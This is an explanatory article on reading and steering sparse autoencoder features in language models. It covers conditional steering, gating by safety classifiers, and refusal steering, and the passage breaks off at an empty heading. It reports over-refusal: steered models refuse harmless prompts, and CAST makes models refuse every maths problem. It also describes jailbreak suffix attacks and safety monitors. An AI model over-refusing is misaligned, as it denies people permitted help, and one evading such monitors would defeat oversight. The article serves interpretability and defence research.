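# Using sparse autoencoder features to steer language models conditionally and to monitor them with classifiers

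## What are sparse autoencoder features, and how can they be read and changed?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few components, called features, drawn from a list of many thousands. In language models, many features correspond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Chinese text or a bug in code.

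The value of a sparse autoencoder feature indicates whether the concept it represents is present, so a program can monitor that value while the model runs, either alone or as one input among many to a classifier. The feature also has a direction inside the model, and pushing the model's activity along that direction changes what the model writes. Researchers call this steering. In conditional steering, a program pushes only when a feature's value indicates that a concept has come up.

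The method took its present form in 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues split 512 neurons of a tiny language model into 4,096 features. Their list of what a good decomposition would allow already included monitoring a feature and changing behaviour through it. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues independently reached similar results in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). In May 2024, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet.

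Researchers outside the large companies mostly work with SAEs that others have trained and released. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features in total, for Google's open Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for Gemma 3, and Alibaba's Qwen team followed with *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Google DeepMind's team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs, even as it released new ones.

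### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. The layer adds the results of both to the vector it received, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

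h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. Later layers work from the same vector, so a change made at one layer affects everything computed afterwards.

Here, h is the activation at one token after one layer. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model with 36 layers, h has 4,096 numbers. It contains no information from later text, because attention uses only the current and earlier tokens. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" is the same in both, so no feature can distinguish the pub from the piece of metal until later tokens.

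The individual numbers in a model's activations are hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They explain this with the superposition hypothesis, under which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons. The directions overlap a little, but few concepts are present at any one token, so the overlap causes limited interference. Researchers train SAEs to try to recover these directions from the activations alone.

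### How an SAE decomposes an activation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those values:

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

h = W_dec f(h) + b + e

W_enc has one row for each feature, and each row is as long as h. The encoder computes a score for each feature by taking the dot product of its row with h and adding the feature's bias from b_enc. The function σ then sets most scores to zero, which gives f(h), the list of feature activations. W_dec has one column for each feature, called its decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, sums the results, and adds the constant vector b. The last term, e, is the error, which is the part of h that this reconstruction misses.

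Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small over billions of tokens:

loss = ‖h − (W_dec f(h) + b)‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first part penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features, with a weight λ that the researchers choose. Using fewer features tends to make reconstruction worse, so training has to balance the two. The SAE learns features that let it reconstruct activations well with only a few active at a time, without being given a list of concepts. The SAEs that *Qwen-Scope* provides for Qwen3-8B have about 64,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 are active at each token, depending on the version.

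Three choices of σ are common.

- ReLU keeps every positive score and sets the rest to zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest scores at each token and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a score only if it clears a threshold learned separately for that feature.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains why plain ReLU fell out of favor. A feature's score is often slightly above zero when its concept is absent, and ReLU lets those small values through. Lowering the bias removes them but also shrinks the activation when the concept is present. A threshold removes the small values and leaves the large ones unchanged. TopK solves the same problem and needs no penalty term in training, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out. But TopK keeps only the highest-scoring features at each token, so a score that counts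 at one token can be dropped at the next because other features scored higher there, which makes a single feature harder to monitor. BatchTopK, a later variant described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), estimates a threshold for use after training.

The error term e is substantial. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. There is therefore good reason to keep e when editing a model through an SAE.

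### Labels

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers usually collect texts on which it is most active, mark the tokens where it fires, and ask a language model to describe in a phrase what the marked tokens share. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that this would cost only about $1,300 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

It is also possible to start from a concept and search for its features. *Qwen-Scope* describes the usual method, which is to run texts with and without the concept through the SAE and select the features whose average activation differs most between the two sets. Jørgensen and Hansen instead match features to the tags that users gave their own posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, so the labels come from people rather than from a language model's guess.

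However a label is produced, it is a hypothesis, as Lamsiyah and colleagues put it in their survey of 138 studies. Labels are often too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" fits every text that activates the feature, but it also fits many texts that don't. A monitor that used this feature to detect the word "stop" would therefore miss most occurrences. Gao and colleagues add that the problem gets worse in larger SAEs, whose features are more specific.

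Labels written from only the strongest examples can also mislead by leaving out what activates a feature more weakly. Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds most strongly to mentions of the bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. EleutherAI found that labels written from examples across the whole range of activations performed better than labels written from only the strongest. In a harder test, it gave a language model only a feature's label and asked for ten sentences that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 labels, the sentences did not activate the feature.

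Steering depends on how a feature affects the model's output, which may differ from what makes the feature fire. EleutherAI examined one feature that fired on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation with no visible pattern, but it made "she" and "her" more likely in the output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes the general point that a label taken from a feature's top-activating contexts may describe when the feature is active rather than how steering with it changes the output.

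The two sometimes agree. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. But they had picked that feature for its clear interpretation, so it is a poor guide to the average feature. An SAE may also lack a feature for the concept someone wants. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE.

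### Reading and writing one feature

To read one feature, a program needs only that feature's encoder row, bias and threshold, and it computes one dot product per token. It can ignore the SAE's thousands of other features unless the SAE uses TopK, which compares features to decide which ones stay active.

Writing uses the decoder direction, which we can call d. Jørgensen and Hansen give the reason for not reusing the encoder row: training shapes that row to detect the feature, and a good detector may draw on other signals besides the one it detects. The simplest way to write is to add a multiple of d to the activation:

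h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The change is the same size at every token, regardless of how active the feature already was.

Clamping sets the feature's activation to a chosen value c instead. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the program splits h into the reconstruction and the error, replaces the one feature's activation with c, rebuilds, and adds the error back. Everything except the edited feature cancels out, so the whole procedure reduces to:

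h′ = h + (c − f)d

Here f is the feature's current activation. Clamping is therefore a form of adding in which the size of the push depends on how active the feature already is. If the error is kept, the edit changes nothing else at that layer, but Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the resulting activation may still be one the model would never produce by itself.

That caution matters because useful pushes tend to be large. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features beyond any value they had seen in ordinary text, typically to between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to repeat a single token indefinitely. Strengths from different papers are hard to compare because the units differ. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports pushes of length 1,000 in a Qwen model whose activations average 1,577 in length over the prompt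 and about 840 over the text it generates.

### A worked example

In this made-up example, an activation h = (2, 1, 3) has three numbers instead of thousands, and a JumpReLU SAE has two features. For simplicity, each feature's encoder row equals its decoder direction, which real training does not require.

| Feature | Encoder row | Bias | Threshold | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "cooking" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | −1 | 0.5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
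| B, "French" | (1, 0, 0) | −1.7 | 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) |

The score of feature A is 0 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 2, which is above the threshold, so A has activation 2. The score of feature B is 1 × 2 − 1.7 = 0.3, which is below the threshold, so B has activation 0. With a ReLU encoder, B would have been active, with activation 0.3.

With the constant b = (1, 0, 1), the reconstruction is 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + (1, 0, 1) = (1, 1.2, 2.6). Subtracting it from h leaves the error, e = (1, −0.2, 0.4).

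Clamping "cooking" to 0 adds (0 − 2) × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, −1.2, −1.6) to the activation, which becomes h′ = (2, −0.2, 1.4). We get the same result if we run the decoder with "cooking" at 0, which returns (1, 0, 1), and then add the error. If we had left out the error, the model would have continued from (1, 0, 1), and part of the change would have been unrelated to cooking.

Clamping "cooking" to 5 instead pushes by 3 units and gives (2, 2.8, 5.4). At a token where "cooking" is already at 0, clamping it to 0 changes nothing, whereas adding −2 times its direction would still shift the model's activations. Clamping to a high value, however, alters nearly every token, even in conversations unrelated to the concept, unless a further condition limits when the clamp is applied.

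The two directions in this example are at right angles, so adding one doesn't change the other. Real SAEs have far more directions than the activation has dimensions, and many of them point in partly similar directions. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) estimates that if two directions have cosine similarity c (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), adding α of one also shifts the other by about α × c. With a similarity of 0.3, adding 4 of "cooking" would shift "French" by about 1.2, more than enough to put it over its threshold.

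### Probes and measures of error

A feature can serve as a detector by itself, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of probes whose labels nobody knows yet. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on raw activations from examples labeled as having or lacking a concept. An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier trained on feature activations instead. It may use thousands of features or just one. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, Gao and colleagues fitted a one-feature classifier to every feature and kept the best one. Most classifiers classify a whole text, so they need a rule for combining the values at its tokens.

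Four measures recur in the experiments.

- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.
- Recall is the share of true cases that raise an alarm.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either of them is low.
- The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the concept that raise an alarm anyway.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages concern weapons, and a classifier flags 60 messages, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40/60, or 67%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%, for an F1 of 0.73. Its false-positive rate is only 20/950, or about 2%, but a third of the messages it flags are harmless, because harmless messages far outnumber those about weapons. If only 5 messages in 1,000 concerned weapons, the same recall and false-positive rate would give about 4 correct flags and 21 false ones.

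## How is steering switched on when a concept appears?

Conditional steering puts an if-then rule in front of the edits described so far. When the edit is an addition, the rule is:

h′ = h + g × αd

Here g is 1 if a specified condition on the model's activations holds, and 0 otherwise. Writing such a rule involves four decisions.

- The trigger is what the program reads. It may be one feature, several features joined by "and" or "or", or a comparison of two features.
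- The threshold is the value at which the trigger counts as present. It comes on top of any cutoff inside the SAE, so a trigger threshold of 0 accepts every activation that survives the encoder, and a higher one ignores weak matches.
- The scope is the stretch of text over which the program judges the condition. It can judge each token separately, the whole prompt at once, or the share of tokens at which the trigger fires. The scope also settles how long steering stays on afterwards.
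- The action is what the program does when the condition holds. It can raise or lower a target feature, stop the model from writing, or call some other piece of code.

### Ember's conditional functions

The company Goodfire built a commercial interface around rules of this kind. On December 23, 2024, it launched Ember, a hosted service that let developers read and edit SAE features in two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The service has since been withdrawn.

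Three functions in Ember tied an action to a condition. `set_when` applied a developer's list of feature edits when the condition held. `abort_when` stopped generation with an error that the developer's program could catch. `handle_when` called a function the developer had written and passed it information about the run's current state. Another tool, AutoConditional, produced the condition from a description such as "when the model talks about whales and penguins". According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, the tool chose both the features and the threshold. Goodfire recommended it for quick prototypes and advised developers to test conditions thoroughly.

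The main example in Goodfire's documentation makes a model talk like a pirate when whales come up. The developer searches for a feature matching "whales" and another matching "talk like a pirate", then adds a rule that sets the pirate feature to 0.4 whenever the whale feature is above 0.75. Other pages use the same example with a whale threshold of 0.3 or 0.1, so these numbers seem to be placeholders. Developers had to find a suitable threshold for each feature themselves.

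A condition could also compare two features. For example, a developer might want a model to refuse only when a feature for real instructions for violence is stronger than one for violence in fiction. The two features would need to be on the same scale, because one may peak at 3 and the other at 40. Goodfire's source code stored each feature's maximum activation in the training data, which a developer could have used to rescale them. The code also mishandled rules that mixed "and" with "or", because it stored all the conditions in a flat list with a single operator. As a result, "(A or B) and C" became "A and B and C", which is true much less often.

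Ember offered two kinds of edit, which Goodfire's code calls "nudge" and "pin". Nudging adds a value to the feature, and pinning clamps the feature to that value. The values were typically between −1 and 1.

The reference page for `set_when` doesn't specify where the feature must fire. Goodfire's *Advanced Functionality*, a tutorial for an earlier version, states that the pirate edit applies if the whale feature has fired "in the prompt or in the generation". The tutorial tests this on Llama 3 8B with two prompts. The model answers a question about squids normally, but its reply to a request to talk about whales begins "Whales, matey!" The squid question is a sensible control because squids are also sea animals, but two prompts can't establish how often the rule applies the edit by mistake.

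Goodfire proposed a more serious use against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. When a feature pattern typical of jailbreaks appeared, the system would turn up a refusal feature. The company claimed that this drastically increased robustness "without affecting performance, latency or cost", and that it had tested the method on jailbreak prompts from the public StrongREJECT collection. Goodfire's *Jailbreak Resistance* repeats the claim but gives no success rate. To support the performance claim, the company would also have needed to show how often the rule fired on ordinary prompts.

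### One rule, token by token

The documentation's rule sets the pirate feature to 0.4 when the whales feature is above 0.75. The trace below applies this rule to a short prompt and reply, using invented activations. The words of the reply stay fixed so that two scopes can be compared on the same text.

| Token | "Whales" activation | Pirate edit if judged at each token | Pirate edit if it stays on after the first firing |
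|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: Tell, me, about | 0 | off | off |
| Prompt: whales | 0.9 | on | on |
| Prompt: full stop | 0.2 | off | on |
| Reply: Whales | 0.95 | on | on |
| Reply: are | 0.3 | off | on |
| Reply: large | 0.4 | off | on |
| Reply: sea | 0.5 | off | on |
| Reply: mammals | 0.8 | on | on |
| Reply: full stop | 0.1 | off | on |

Checking each token separately leaves gaps in the steering. The model predicts the first word of its reply at the prompt's full stop, where the whale feature is only at 0.2, so the program makes no edit there. The edit at "whales" can still have some influence, because later tokens use information from that position through attention. But the positions where the style of a reply is determined are often not the ones where the topic is mentioned. If steering stays on after the feature first fires, it covers the whole reply, but it also affects an answer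 about income tax later in the conversation unless the developer adds a rule for switching it off.

The program could instead make one decision for the whole prompt, which would then depend on how it pools the token activations. The maximum over the five prompt tokens is 0.9, which is above the threshold, but the average is 0.22, well below it. The program could also require a minimum share of tokens to fire. Only one token in five fires here, so a rule that required a quarter would not switch steering on. A long prompt with one passing mention of whales would have the same maximum but a much smaller share. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) uses this kind of rule, clamping features linked to unwanted knowledge only when enough of the input's tokens activate them.

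In a real run, the pirate edit would change the words of the reply, which would in turn change the later whale activations. Pirate talk often mentions ships and the sea, so it might even keep the whale feature active. Measuring the trigger on ordinary text misses this feedback, so a careful test runs the complete rule on complete replies.

Some recent methods replace parts of the handwritten rule with learned ones. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy that picks a feature to steer at each token, so no threshold has to be set by hand. *SteerAct* (2026), a method for models that control robots, compares a feature's whole activation history so far with successful and failed runs to determine whether to intervene and how strongly.

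### Clamping to zero is already conditional

Clamping a feature to zero is a common edit that needs no separate trigger, because it changes nothing where the feature is inactive, provided the program keeps the reconstruction error. In terms of the four choices, the trigger and the target are the same feature, the threshold is the SAE's own, the scope is each token, and the action is to remove any activation of the feature.

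Other similar edits can change the activation even when the feature is inactive. Adding a fixed negative multiple of the feature's direction shifts every token. Clamping the feature to a negative value such as −5 does too, because an inactive feature then moves from 0 to −5. Orthogonalization subtracts the activation's entire component along the direction, whether or not the feature is active. In the previous section's worked example, the activation was (2, 1, 3) and the "French" feature, with direction (1, 0, 0), was below its threshold. Clamping "French" to zero leaves that activation unchanged, but orthogonalization turns it into (0, 1, 3).

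Sieve is a project that used SAE features to keep a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). In a forum comment, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was not surprised that Sieve's edit did less damage than an instruction in the prompt, because the edit does nothing unless the feature fires, while the instruction is there for every input. Nanda added that much then depends on how well the encoder works as a classifier. When another commenter asked whether every clamp to zero is conditional in this sense, Nanda agreed, and thought orthogonalization should also be fairly harmless where the direction is absent, but that ordinary steering probably always has side effects.

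Nanda's caveat about the encoder applies to every rule in this section, since conditional steering can be no more selective than its trigger. The effect of a false alarm depends on how much of the reply it steers. If a trigger fires wrongly at one token in 1,000 and steering applies only to the tokens where it fires, a 1,000-token reply contains about one mistaken edit on average. If steering instead stays on after the first firing, about 63% of such replies would be steered by mistake from some point onward (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, treating the errors as independent). Real errors tend to cluster in particular texts, which would lower that figure, but a rule that stays on still needs a trigger with far fewer false alarms.

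### Triggers that need no SAE

A program can also use the raw activations to determine when to steer. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAST, the usual point of comparison in later work. CAST uses two vectors. The program adds the behavior vector to the activations, which makes the model refuse in the paper's experiments. The condition vector c represents a kind of prompt, such as harmful requests.

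To find c, Lee and colleagues run prompts of the chosen kind and other prompts through the model. They average each prompt's activations over its tokens, subtract the overall mean, and take the direction along which the averages vary most (the first principal component). During use, the program projects the current activation h onto c and computes the cosine similarity between h and that projection. The result is near 0 when h has almost no component along c. The switch then compares it with a threshold θ:

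g = 1 if sim(h, projection of h onto c) > θ, otherwise 0

The comparison may be "less than" instead of "greater than", depending on the layer. A grid search tries combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction, and keeps the one with the best F1 on the training prompts.

For their harmfulness condition, Lee and colleagues had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories, and paired each with a harmless one. For the open chat model Hermes 2 Pro, their search produced the condition of a similarity below 0.048 at layer 7. They then tested this rule on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones.

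| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

This rule separates harmful from harmless prompts well for a method that involves no retraining. However, almost half the prompts were harmful in both the test set and the data used to set the threshold. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, the rates for Hermes 2 Pro would mean about 14 additional refusals of harmless prompts and 0.64 of harmful ones per 1,000 prompts.

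CAST conditions combine much as Ember's do. Lee and colleagues made models refuse if a prompt matched either hate speech or legal advice. Reversing the comparison let them make a model refuse every subject except one, such as health questions. Models under the reversed rule also refused subjects missing from the training prompts, such as gambling and malware. The rule worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the others, as hate speech was compared with legal opinions. Rules that added refusal for some subjects and removed it for others tended to interfere with each other.

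*AlphaSteer* (2025) found that with CAST switched on, every model it tested scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, because the models refused to answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity values for mathematics problems fell mostly on the harmful side of the threshold. The direction of the comparison may help to explain this. A "less than" rule switches steering on when an activation lacks something, and text unlike the training prompts may lack it too. A rule that requires an SAE feature to be above a threshold stays off by default on unfamiliar text, although the feature can misfire in other ways.

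Descriptions of CAST also differ on when it checks the condition and how long it steers. Lee and colleagues write that either the prompt or generated text can meet the condition, and that the program then adds the behavior vector in all later steps. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses their published code, reports that the check runs only while the model processes the prompt. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, describe CAST as a gate that depends on the current activation and can open and close from token to token. Results for "CAST" from different papers may therefore come from different rules.

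A yes-or-no switch also means the threshold gives only coarse control over steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a stricter CAST trigger makes it hard to reduce toxic text even with very strong steering, because in most cases the steering never starts. The paper's method, DSAS, lets g take any value between 0 and 1. A probe estimates how strongly the unwanted behavior is present, and DSAS scales the steering to match.

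CAST and DSAS add their whole vector whenever they act, while GAPS also chooses which numbers in the activation to change. Fereidouni and colleagues call each of these numbers a neuron, and change a neuron only if it passes two gates.

The first gate is fixed in advance and keeps only the neurons whose values reliably differ between, say, toxic and harmless examples. For each neuron, the method estimates the chance that a random toxic example gives it a higher value than a random harmless one does. An uninformative neuron would score 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, the gate drops every neuron that scores between about 0.39 and 0.61.

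The second gate applies a likelihood test at every token. From the same examples, the method fits two bell curves to each neuron's values, one for toxic text and one for harmless text. It changes the neuron only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve. If a neuron averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with equal spread, the dividing line is 1, so the method would change the neuron at 1.4 but not at 0.6. The test assumes that the two kinds of text are equally common. Fereidouni and colleagues note that someone who expects mostly harmless text could lower the assumed share of toxic text, and the gate would then change neurons less often.

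The gates were tested on prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, and each method was judged by its strongest result within a fixed limit on lost capability. Without steering, Google's Gemma 3 4B wrote toxic text in 6.52% of continuations. CAST reduced this to 3.70%, DSAS to 3.52%, and DSAS with both gates to 0.48%. Most of the gain came from the likelihood test, which reached 1.26% without the fixed gate. The 0.48% figure is the best case among several settings. On a second task, removing a concept such as "baby" or "church" from the model's writing, DSAS with both gates still left 53% of the original mentions in Gemma and 59% in a small Qwen model.

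### What an SAE trigger saves and costs

The methods in the previous part all start with labeled examples. For each of its narrower subjects, CAST used 700 training prompts on that subject and 3,500 on others, followed by the grid search, though Lee and colleagues could repeat most of their experiments within an hour. An SAE provides thousands of detectors before anyone chooses what to detect. A developer can search their labels, pick one and write a rule in minutes, and a colleague can read the rule and see roughly what it is for. With a condition vector, the colleague would have to look at the examples used to make it.

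A developer who skips the training set still needs examples with and without the concept to set the threshold or measure how often the rule misfires. Skipping the training set helps most when good examples are hard to collect or when someone wants to try many rules quickly.

In exchange, the developer needs an SAE trained for the right model and layer, with a feature for the concept whose label matches its behavior. With CAST, anyone who can write examples of a concept can build a condition for it. Goodfire's *our approach to safety* explains that the company also filtered out Ember features associated with dangerous, explicit or malicious content, to prevent misuse. A safety rule might need those features as triggers, though researchers could request access to them.

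### When the trigger fires too late

A feature can fire only on text that already exists. Suppose a user asks for the largest animal and the model replies, "The largest animal is the blue whale." The whale feature might reach 0.4 at "blue" and pass the 0.75 threshold only at "whale". If steering toward pirate speech starts there, the model has already answered in ordinary English. That delay is harmless here, but if the subject is a dangerous recipe, the feature may not pass its threshold until the model has written a step of the recipe.

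Steering that starts when a concept appears also has to counteract the earlier text, which the model still attends to and which may already make the concept likely. For example, a program that has imported a regular expression library is likely to use a regular expression a few lines later. Turning down the feature at the first regular expression doesn't remove the import.

The choice of layers also affects when steering can begin. If the program reads the trigger at layer 7 and steers from layer 15, it can act on the same token, before the model chooses the next one. If the trigger is in a later layer than the target, the model has already computed the target layer for that token, so steering can begin only at the next token unless the program runs the current one again. *C-ΔΘ* searched for CAST's condition in the first 15 layers, or the first half of smaller models, following a finding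 by Lee and colleagues that early layers gave the most reliable signals.

Checking the prompt before the model starts writing avoids the delay and suits requests that are recognizably harmful, but it misses concepts that first appear in the reply. A lower threshold starts steering earlier in the reply but causes more false alarms. In the whale example, a threshold of 0.35 would start steering at "blue", but it might also do so at "blue sky".

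Stopping the model is safer if nobody has seen the text yet. In one of Goodfire's examples for `abort_when`, the service returns the reply all at once, so an abort discards everything. If the service streams its reply, the user can already see the words that came before the abort. A program can also delete the last stretch of text, switch steering on and have the model generate it again. This repairs the beginning of the stretch as well as the end, but the service has to hold back its output for a while and generate some tokens twice.

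## Does conditional steering do less damage than steering all the time?

Always-on steering can change a model's behavior as intended and still damage the model too much to be useful. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, refuse more unsafe requests. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer, then asked the model for a manual on making Molotov cocktails, which it refused to write. In that refusal, 52 features fired on at least two tokens. They clamped each of these features to 12 in turn and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that includes many jailbreaks. Feature 22373 raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most, so they used it in the main experiments.

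| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%. The stronger clamp lowered the model's score most of the way to that level.

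Unnecessary refusals don't explain the fall in exam scores, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers. Accuracy fell across all the groups of MMLU subjects, including mathematics, and the steered model chose option C far more often than the others. The model still scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K when its activations passed through the SAE with nothing clamped, so the SAE's reconstruction error wasn't the cause either. Clamping a philosophy feature instead led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. That clamp did similar damage, so the problem isn't specific to refusal.

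Weaker steering does much less damage, even when it is always on. O'Brien and colleagues also tested an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request to keep the model from refusing. Clamping two refusal features to 4 at every token cut the attack's success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU fell by only 3 points and GSM8K rose by 2. Conditional steering therefore matters most when only strong steering works.

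### The same clamp behind a safety classifier

In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues add a gate, which is a test that decides whether to steer. Their gate is WildGuard, a separate classifier based on Mistral 7B, a language model about twice the size of Phi-3 Mini. Phi-3 Mini runs normally unless WildGuard classifies the prompt as unsafe, in which case the program clamps feature 22373 to 12.

With the gate, the model refused 85.9% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9.1% of safe ones. It scored 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K. Compared with steering all the time, the gate kept 73% of the gain in correct refusals and avoided about 95% of the added wrong refusals and about 92% of the loss on MMLU. It lost the other 27% of the gain because the classifier did not flag some unsafe prompts.

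WildGuard is a favorable test for this gate because the classifier and the prompts come from the same project. The classifier also judged whether each reply was a refusal. XSTest, a second set of prompts, is a partial check because GPT-4o judged the replies to it. It includes safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Always-on steering raised the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 21.6% to 45.6%, while gated steering raised it only to 22.0%.

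Once a classifier has flagged a prompt, the program could return a fixed refusal instead of steering the model. It would then refuse every flagged prompt, and only the classifier's mistakes would harm ordinary users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering on borderline prompts, where the classifier is uncertain. Steering toward caution might be better than refusing outright in those cases, but their experiment steers on every flagged prompt, so it doesn't test this use.

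They also tried a rule without a separate classifier, multiplying the refusal feature's activation by a constant instead of clamping it. An inactive feature stays at zero under this rule, so steering happens only when the feature is already active. Multiplying by 100 raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts to 32.8% and left refusals of unsafe ones unchanged at 90.5%. Multiplying by 500 reduced MMLU accuracy to 1.8%, far below guessing. The feature was evidently active at low levels on ordinary exam questions, and multiplication made those small activations large. Steering only when the activation exceeded those low levels might have prevented this.

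### Sieve and its baselines

Sieve, the project that kept a model from writing regular expressions, tested conditional steering on a problem at Benchify, a company that used language models to write fuzz tests. These tests run a program on many generated inputs to look for failures. Benchify had noticed that tests with regular expressions were more likely to raise false alarms than tests built on ordinary string methods. Neither better prompts nor asking a second model to rewrite the tests had solved the problem.

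Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Sieve*, worked with a published SAE for a small Gemma model and with SAEs of their own for Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the Llama SAEs on one billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions, which took only about nine hours of computing on one A100 graphics processor. The code for Tilde Research's *Sieve* offers several interventions:

- The constant SAE intervention steers with the chosen features at every token.
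- The per-input intervention decides once for a whole input.
- The per-token intervention acts only at tokens where the features fire.
- A steering vector pushes along the difference between average activations on contrasting examples.
- A probe-based intervention uses the direction that an activation probe has learned.

Tilde Research ran each method at several strengths, with 200 generated tests per setting, and used MMLU to check for damage. It reports that the SAE methods gave the best tradeoff between control and damage throughout. However, the default settings compare two conditional SAE interventions with a steering vector that is always on, so any difference could come from the condition, the direction or both. Comparing the conditional and constant SAE interventions better isolates the effect of the condition.

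The result drew attention because, if it held up, it was the first known use of SAEs on a problem that researchers hadn't chosen for themselves. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the AI Alignment Forum, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks wasn't convinced that the probes had been tested fairly. Marks thought that collecting good training examples for regular expressions was "tricky and annoying" rather than fundamentally hard, and saw about a 30% chance that the team had simply been unlucky with its probes. Marks was also surprised that steering was more precise than a prompt, and guessed that larger models would follow the long instructions without help.

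Another commenter asked about rejection sampling, which checks each output for regular expressions and regenerates any output that contains them. The Sieve team replied that this was a strong baseline they hadn't considered. Both Marks and the team expected that a program would have to regenerate whole blocks of code, not just single lines.

Rejection sampling needs more attempts as the number of rules grows. If a model breaks one rule in 10% of its attempts, it needs an average of 1/0.9, or 1.11, attempts for each acceptable output. With 20 independent rules, each broken 10% of the time, it needs 1/0.9²⁰, or 8.2. If steering reduced each failure rate to 1%, the model would need only 1.2 attempts for all 20 rules. Benchify had a single rule, so rejection sampling could have been simple and taken little extra compute.

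A short program can also recognize a regular expression by searching the text. An SAE trigger is more useful for concepts that no text search can find, and the Sieve team said it was looking for tasks involving such concepts. Benchify never put the system into production because it was prioritizing other parts of its software.

### Static clamping and Dynamic SAE Guardrails

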